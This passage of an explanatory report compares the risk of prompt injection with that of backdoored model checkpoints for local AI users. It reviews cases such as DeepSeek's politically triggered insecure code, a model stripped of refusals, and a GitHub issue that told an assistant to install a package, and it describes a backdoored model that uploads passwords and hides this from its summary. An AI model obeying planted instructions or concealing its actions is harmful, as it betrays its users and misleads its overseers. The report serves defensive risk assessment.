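For someone who writes software for a Uyghur group, this behaviour works much like a backdoor with an ambient trigger, but the effect is much smaller than that of the deliberate backdoors in laboratory studies. SilentCall's models issued the malicious command on nearly every triggered request and almost never otherwise, while the Tibet message made DeepSeek-R1's code only somewhat less secure on average. An attacker who wanted to plant flaws in Tibetan control systems could have built a much more effective backdoor.

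CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to follow them might have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. That association could then have affected the code it wrote. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly in others. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to confirm this explanation.

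Six days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington, covered the same research in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The headline suggests the intention that CrowdStrike had judged unlikely, so anyone counting backdoors from headlines would probably have included this case.

### Booz Allen's tests and the House report

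In 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether four Chinese models write worse code for the US government. In one task, the models built an internal tool for managing user accounts, once for an ordinary user and once for a government agency. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Qwen3-Coder's government version had about 130% more vulnerabilities than its ordinary version. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed smaller increases. Claude Opus 4.6, the American model in the comparison, wrote more secure code for the government than for the ordinary user.

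The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, doesn't fit the pattern, because it had the lowest overall vulnerability score of any model, including the American one. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to how secure its code will be, even in this test.

Booz Allen (2026) acknowledges that its evidence falls short of showing backdoors. Yet it also writes that ordinary tools can't catch "this level of tradecraft", a word that implies a deliberate operation, and recommends banning untrusted models from government work and critical infrastructure. A ban might be sensible as a precaution, since insecure code is dangerous whatever its cause, but the tests don't show whether anyone intended the flaws.

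The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. Its fifth finding is that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is true of any open-weight model with a hidden trigger, so the finding's significance depends on the evidence behind it.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on roughly the first 20 pages of the 50-page House report, describes two pieces of evidence. The first is research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, the same kind of effect that CrowdStrike measured. The second is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Someone had also reduced its refusals of harmful requests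 from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Neither is evidence of a deliberate backdoor, and the Zhipu example concerns people using a model against others rather than a model harming its own user.

The committees' example from South Korea is also about misuse. An attacker reportedly broke into several large banks with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The report has a classified annex, which may contain evidence that outsiders can't assess.

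Much of the report is about economic dependence. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees also accept that running these models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. The same holds for a home computer, as long as the model isn't an agent that can upload files.

The report also shows how hard it can be to trace a model's origin. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. If someone found a backdoor in a popular base model, many people might not realise they were using a version of it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees recommend a standard for recording where models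 come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Both would help trace a backdoor once someone had found it.

### What a lack of confirmed backdoors would show

Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen claims to have found a deliberate backdoor. Even if nobody had ever confirmed a malicious one in a published checkpoint, the reassurance would depend on how likely people are to notice and confirm such attacks. Suppose that $N$ of them have harmed someone, and that each has an independent chance $q$ of being confirmed. The chance that none is confirmed is

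$$(1-q)^N$$

If half of such attacks became known ($q = 0.5$), the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 6% for four attacks and about 3% for five. If one in a hundred became known ($q = 0.01$), there would still be a 5% chance that 298 attacks all stayed hidden. A count of zero could therefore mean almost no attacks or hundreds. Nobody knows $q$ for backdoors, but there are good reasons to think it is lower than for prompt injection.

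*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* identifies the GitHub issue used in the Cline attack. The issue's title told an AI assistant to install a stranger's package, which has few innocent explanations. Someone who finds suspicious behaviour in a model's weights still has to work out whether anybody intended it, as the dispute over DeepSeek shows.

A backdoor triggered by the year 2028 would not have caused any incidents yet, and one that has already activated could be mistaken for something else. Suppose a model like SilentCall's uploads a user's passwords and leaves this out of its summary. Weeks later, the user finds that someone has broken into an account. They would probably blame a leaked password or ordinary malware, and might never suspect the model.

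A lack of confirmed cases would still be useful evidence against some kinds of backdoor. If a popular model often tried to contact an unknown server, some of its users would probably notice the traffic. Cline's rogue release, which did something visible on every machine, lasted only about eight hours. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence against backdoors that are in an obscure fine-tune, have a rare trigger or only make code slightly less secure.

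Attackers may also have little reason to use backdoors while easier methods work. Miasma's creators got into Microsoft's projects without altering any model weights. Backdoors may therefore be rare, whether or not anyone can detect them, but attackers' incentives could change as more people let local agents handle valuable accounts.

### What the counts leave out

The record of prompt injections is incomplete too. If an injected email makes an assistant leave a message out of its summary, the user may never find out. Someone who runs a model at home probably keeps few logs and has nobody to report an attack to. Cline is a public project, so Khan could check its automated job records for signs of tampering. Most companies' internal agents leave no public records, so lists of incidents probably overrepresent open-source projects.

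Even an organisation that knows about an attack can misjudge it. Six days before the rogue release, Cline told Khan that it had revoked all its publishing credentials and found no unauthorised releases.

Other practices push the counts up. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) is an entry on Booz Allen's tests in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It describes what the code could lead to, not an actual attack. Adding up such entries would count experiments along with real harm. Repeated coverage can also inflate a total, though the AI Incident Database, a separate project, avoids this by grouping reports of the Cline attack under a single entry.

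## How to estimate and compare the two risks

Users can roughly estimate their risk from each attack by splitting it into a few quantities, estimating each one and multiplying the estimates. They can't get this from incident counts, which don't measure how likely either attack is to harm a particular user. Some of the estimates will be guesses, but the calculation shows which guesses matter and which risk is larger in a given set-up.

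### The chance of harm from prompt injection

Let $n$ be the number of outside items (emails, files, web pages, tool results) that the model reads in a year. Let $q$ be the share of those items that carry a relevant attack, and $s$ the chance that such an attack succeeds. One item does harm with probability $qs$, so the chance that at least one of $n$ items does harm is

$$R_{\text{injection}} = 1 - (1 - qs)^n$$

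When the result is small, it is almost the same as $nqs$, the expected number of successful attacks.

An attack is relevant only if it could work in this set-up. For example, an instruction to forward emails can't work on a model that has no email tool. The success rate $s$ has to cover every step from the model reading the text to the harm itself, but published rates often cover only the steps up to the harmful tool call.

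Suppose a connected agent reads 10,000 outside items a year, 1 in 100,000 carries a relevant attack, and 5% of those attacks succeed. These figures are invented, though 5% is within the range that models showed in the Gray Swan competition. The risk is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001 \times 0.05)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.5\%$$

The agent has roughly a 10% chance of reading any relevant attack that year, and one attack in 20 works.

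The formula assumes that items are independent, so it overstates the risk when attackers reuse their texts, as they often do. Suppose 20 attacks reach a model in a year. If each independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If all 20 are copies of one text that either always works on this model or never does, that chance is only 5%. This hardly matters in the earlier example of the agent, which would rarely read even one attack.

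The competition offers some support for using a constant success rate. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. They also suspect that a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results, so $s$ depends on who is attacking.

The success rate also depends on how much the attacker practises. Participants could see a model's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. Only 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. An attacker can select texts in the same way by first testing them on their own copy of an open-weight model, so the higher figure may be a better guide to how often an attack prepared for that model would succeed.

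### The chance of harm from a backdoored checkpoint

For poisoning, let $p$ be the chance that the checkpoint has a malicious backdoor, $t$ the chance that its trigger appears during the year, and $h$ the chance that the payload then does harm:

$$R_{\text{poisoning}} \approx p \times t \times h$$

With invented values of 1 in 1,000 for $p$, 50% for $t$ and 100% for $h$, the risk is 0.05%.

The product is exact if $t$ describes only backdoored checkpoints and $h$ describes only those whose trigger has appeared. Multiplying separate averages assumes that triggers and payloads are unrelated. Suppose half of all backdoors have a trigger that this user will certainly type but a payload that needs a missing tool, and the other half have a workable payload but a trigger that never appears. Both averages are 50%, so multiplying them gives an estimate that a quarter of the backdoors would do harm,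 but none would. The estimate can also be too low, because an attacker who targets coding agents will probably choose both a trigger and a payload that suit them.

The value of $t$ depends heavily on the kind of trigger. If the trigger is the current year, $t$ is close to 100% once that year begins. A delivered trigger must arrive in an outside item, so its chance of appearing grows with $n$, just as injection risk does. If 1 in 100,000 items contains the trigger, an agent that reads 10,000 items has about a 10% chance of encountering it. In an offline chat with no pasted text, the chance is close to zero.

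An unreliable backdoor can still have a high $h$ if its trigger appears often. In the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues, results for the most successful attack implied at least an 8% chance of a harmful command per attempt. If attempts are independent, 30 triggered requests at 8% each give a 92% chance of at least one harmful command.

### The three set-ups compared

Setting the two risks equal gives the number of outside items at which neither is larger:

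$$n = \frac{p\,t\,h}{q\,s} = \frac{0.0005}{0.0000005} = 1{,}000$$

With these figures, a connected agent faces a greater risk from injection than from its checkpoint if it reads more than about 1,000 outside items a year, or three a day, and the example agent reads ten times that many.

The next table uses the same $p$, $q$ and $t$ for all three reference set-ups. All the inputs are invented.

| Set-up | Outside items a year ($n$) | Success per attack ($s$) | Harm once triggered ($h$) | Injection risk | Poisoning risk |
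|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline chat | 0 | Not needed | 10% | 0 | 0.005% |
| Offline document assistant | 2,000 | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Connected agent | 10,000 | 5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

In an offline chat, injection risk is zero because no outside text gets in. The poisoning risk falls to a tenth of the agent's because the payload can do harm only if the user acts on it. Isolation therefore lowers both risks and makes poisoning the larger of the two. Pasting in outside text restores some injection risk. If $s$ is also 5% for pasted text, the two risks are equal at 100 pasted texts a year.

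The document assistant's 5% success rate is the product of two probabilities. The model follows half of the planted instructions, which is close to the 57% that Watson and colleagues measured for instructions inside documents. The user then acts on the altered answer one time in ten, the same rate as for a backdoor's payload. Leaving out the second step for injection but keeping it for poisoning would inflate injection's estimated risk tenfold relative to poisoning's.

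The choice of $q$ can matter more than anything else in the table, because some documents come from people with a reason to cheat. Suppose a firm uses an offline assistant to score 500 CVs a year. One applicant in 200 hides an instruction, and half of those instructions get the applicant an undeserved interview. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{200} \times 0.5\right)^{500} \approx 71\%$$

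Someone whose model reads several kinds of text should therefore calculate $nqs$ for each kind and add the results. A hundred posts from a forum where 1 in 1,000 carries an attack contribute as much risk as 10,000 ordinary items where 1 in 100,000 does. Blocking that forum could reduce the risk more than halving everything else the model reads.

### Varying the least certain inputs

The least certain figures are $q$ and $p$, either of which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For the connected agent, the following table shows which risk is larger when $q$ and $p$ both vary by that much, with the resulting risks in brackets.

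| | $p$ = 1 in 10,000 (0.005%) | $p$ = 1 in 1,000 (0.05%) | $p$ = 1 in 100 (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ = 1 in 1,000,000 (0.05%) | Injection, 10 times | About equal | Poisoning, 10 times |
| $q$ = 1 in 100,000 (0.5%) | Injection, 100 times | Injection, 10 times | About equal |
| $q$ = 1 in 10,000 (4.9%) | Injection, about 1,000 times | Injection, about 100 times | Injection, about 10 times |

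Injection is the larger risk in six of the nine cases, and poisoning in one. For the connected agent, injection is probably the greater concern, but a user who downloads checkpoints from unknown publishers could have a $p$ in the right-hand column. In the offline chat, changing $q$ does not affect the order, because $q$ is multiplied by zero.

Uncertainty about $q$ also raises the estimate. If the three values of $q$ are equally likely, the average injection risk is 1.8%, more than three times the 0.5% for the middle value, because the high value raises the average far more than the low value lowers it. Using only the middle of the plausible range would therefore understate the risk.

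The same figures help a user decide what to fix first. In the original example, a limit on the agent's tools that halved both $s$ and $h$ would reduce the injection risk by 0.25 percentage points and the poisoning risk by 0.025. A scan that lowered $p$ to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the total risk by 0.045 points. The tool limit would therefore reduce risk about six times as much as the scan in this example, though it would have no effect in an offline chat.

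### From chance to expected loss

Two equally likely risks can do very different amounts of damage, so each probability has to be multiplied by its damage. If either attack on the connected agent would cost its owner $2,000 in stolen money and lost time, the expected loss is about $10 a year from injection and $1 from poisoning.

The comparison also assumes that both attacks do equal damage. A backdoor can keep stealing for months, while an injected email may work only once. If the backdoor would cost $20,000, the expected losses are equal. The work of repair also varies. A home user may only need to download another model to replace a backdoored one, but a company that has fine-tuned the model on its own data would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

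When an attack can succeed repeatedly, the expected number of successes is more useful than the chance of at least one. The firm with 500 CVs can expect

$$500 \times \tfrac{1}{200} \times 0.5 = 1.25$$

undeserved interviews a year. At $100 each, the expected loss is $125. Harm is likely here but minor, and a recruiter who reads the shortlisted CVs will limit it.

An isolated machine can have a small risk but a larger expected loss than a connected one. Suppose the developer of the clinic's booking site uses an offline model, and a planted flaw has a 50% chance of getting through review and exposing patients' records. With the earlier values of $p$ and $t$, the yearly risk is 0.025%. If a breach costs $200,000, the expected loss is $50, five times the connected agent's expected loss from injection. Isolation protects the laptop, but not the records that the code can expose once it runs on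 the site. The $50 average is also a poor guide for a clinic that would have to close after losing $200,000, which has good reason to pay for a careful review.

### New items and new checkpoints

Every new item gives an attacker another chance at injection. Poisoning risk depends on the checkpoint, so it rises much more slowly for someone who keeps the same one. Over five years, the example agent reads 50,000 items, and its injection risk grows from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Its poisoning risk cannot exceed $p$, or 0.1%, however long the user keeps the checkpoint. If the trigger has a 50% chance of appearing each year, the poisoning risk after five years is 0.097%.

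People who like trying new models are in a different position. For $m$ checkpoints from unrelated sources, the poisoning risk is

$$1 - (1 - p\,t\,h)^m$$

Running ten checkpoints a year raises the poisoning risk to 0.5%, the same as the agent's injection risk. This assumes that the user gives each checkpoint the same access and runs it long enough for its trigger to appear. The user could avoid most of that increase by trying unfamiliar models in an offline chat and connecting only the chosen one to tools.

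Changing models can still be worthwhile. In one test, SecPO's training cut the attack success rate to about a ninth. If a replacement checkpoint reduced the example agent's $s$ by the same factor, its injection risk would fall from 0.5% to about 0.05%. The new checkpoint would add a poisoning risk of 0.05 percentage points, so the reduction in injection risk would be about nine times the added poisoning risk. For an offline chat, the same checkpoint would add a poisoning risk without reducing injection risk.

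### When many people use one checkpoint

Suppose 10,000 people each run the example agent with the same checkpoint. On average, injection harms about 50 of them a year. If the attacks are independent, the number will usually be between 36 and 64.

Poisoning harms an average of five of the 10,000 people a year, but the actual number is very unlikely to be five. There is a 99.9% chance that the checkpoint is clean and poisoning harms nobody. Otherwise, the checkpoint has a backdoor that harms about 5,000 people. If the trigger is the current year, the backdoor could harm all 10,000 in the same week.

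The individual user's risk is 0.05% in either case. The difference matters to anyone responsible for many users, such as a company, a hub or an insurer. A company with 200 identical agents could lose control of all of them at once. If it split them evenly between two unrelated checkpoints, it would roughly double the chance of having a bad one, but each bad one would affect only half the agents. The average loss would be the same, but half the machines would still be usable during an incident.

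Two checkpoints with different names might share a backdoor if both were fine-tuned from the same poisoned base model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that flaws in a foundation model (a general model that others adapt) can affect many applications and their users.

Injection can also harm many people at once. The same weights respond in much the same way on every machine, so an attack text that works on one copy of a popular local model may work on every other copy that processes it. But the attacker still has to get the text to each copy, for instance by putting it on a widely read page, and blocking that page would stop the attack.

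### Which inputs have evidence behind them

A user can measure some of the six inputs directly, while others are little more than guesses.

| Input | What it can be based on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $n$, outside items read | The harness's logs | Few home users keep complete logs |
| $q$, share with a relevant attack | Inspecting logged items; surveys of real web pages | Varies greatly by source, and surveys don't match one user's reading |
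| $s$, success per attack | Benchmarks and competitions | Depends on the attacker, the harness and what counts as success |
| $p$, chance of a backdoor | The checkpoint's source, scans and confirmed cases | Backdoors may go unnoticed |
| $t$, chance the trigger appears | The user's own words and inputs, for a suspected type of trigger | Nobody knows which triggers real attackers use |
| $h$, harm once triggered | The model's tools, permissions and network access | Depends on how well people check its output |

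Even a full log tells a user less about $q$ than they might hope. Suppose someone inspects $N$ items perfectly and finds no attack. The highest $q$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-q)^N = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 10,000 clean items, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the value in the worked example. With $s$ at 5%, the injection risk for another year of 10,000 items could then be as high as 14%. About 300,000 clean items would be needed to support a $q$ of 1 in 100,000, and attackers could change their behavior before anyone had read them all.

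The same rule applies to checkpoints. To support a $p$ below 1 in 1,000, someone would have to examine about 3,000 checkpoints with a perfect detector and find no backdoors. Today's scanners aren't perfect, and a sample of obscure fine-tunes would be weak evidence about a major developer's official release.

Despite these gaps, the estimates can help compare two versions of one set-up. A user who halves the number of outside items roughly halves a small injection risk, even without knowing $q$.

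### How NIST and OWASP treat the two threats

The two best-known general guides don't supply the missing numbers. Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by the attacker's goals. Data poisoning and indirect prompt injection both appear under attacks on availability (stopping a system from working) and integrity (making it give wrong results). Indirect injection and backdoors both appear under attacks on privacy. The taxonomy helps a user list what could go wrong, but it doesn't rank the threats by priority.

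NIST defines risk using the same two parts as the calculation above, the extent of a threat and the severity of its outcome. The taxonomy does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that is "highly contextual".

OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks both risks in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The list, published in August 2026, is for people who build and protect applications that use language models. Prompt injection is first, supply chain risks are fourth, and data and model poisoning is fifth.

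According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the ranking weights a practitioner vote at 75% and incident data at 25%. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would not have been in the top ten based on incident data alone.

OWASP attributes this gap to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it argues that teams work hard to stop injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". In the formula, incidents reflect the product $nqs$, and a well-defended company keeps $s$ low. A home user with weaker defences could receive the same attacks and suffer more harm, so a low count elsewhere would not show that the home user's risk is low.

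The explanation is plausible, but a low count doesn't prove it. The count would also be low if attackers rarely tried injection or victims rarely noticed it. Invicti goes too far in treating the low count as a sign that defences are working. Someone could use the same reasoning to explain away a low count for any threat, including backdoors, which are even harder to detect. Vulnerability databases also mostly record flaws in products, and one entry can correspond to no victims or thousands.

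The list's categories don't match the two risks compared here. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* describes the supply chain entry as covering third-party models, adapters and conversion pipelines, so a backdoored download could belong there or under poisoning. Splitting one threat between two entries can push both down the list. The supply chain entry also includes ordinary malware in model files, and the poisoning entry includes text planted in a document collection that a model searches, which counts as prompt injection in this report.

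Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs, ranks third. It rose from sixth in the previous edition, a bigger rise than any other entry except unbounded consumption, which covers runaway computing costs. Excessive agency isn't itself an attack, but it raises $s$ for injection and $h$ for poisoning, so its high rank is a reason to limit a local agent's powers whichever attack its owner fears more.

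A general ranking also doesn't show how much the risks differ. The first could be twice or a thousand times as risky as the fifth, and the order need not hold for any one user. OWASP's order is right for the connected agent in the worked example but wrong for the offline chat, because $n$ is zero there. Chu makes a related criticism of lists organised by type of attack, which don't show which component is vulnerable or how long an attack takes to do harm. A local user needs to know both to decide whether to check the download or the incoming files.

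OWASP allows for such differences in a separate guide, the AI Exchange. In the guide's risk analysis, OWASP tells readers to identify the threats to their own system and estimate the likelihood and impact of each. The guide has one threat model for organisations that use a generative model as it is and another for those that train or fine-tune one. The second group has to consider its own training data as well as the model it started with.

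The project has also developed AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. An unsigned wiki page titled *OWASP* dates version 0.8 to March 2026 and describes it as an extension of CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. Such a score could help a user estimate the damage from a known flaw, but it would not be enough to determine how many hostile documents will reach that user's machine or whether a particular checkpoint has a backdoor.

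The incident data also help in comparing both attacks with ordinary errors. Misinformation, which OWASP defines as false or misleading output that people or programs might act on, ranks seventh overall but came near the top by incidents. Attackers can cause it, but so can a model's ordinary mistakes. Someone who uses an offline chat for a year will almost certainly get some wrong answers from a clean model, while the chance of harm from a backdoor in the example is 1 in 20,000. Checking important answers reduces both risks, and ordinary mistakes alone are reason enough for this user to do it.
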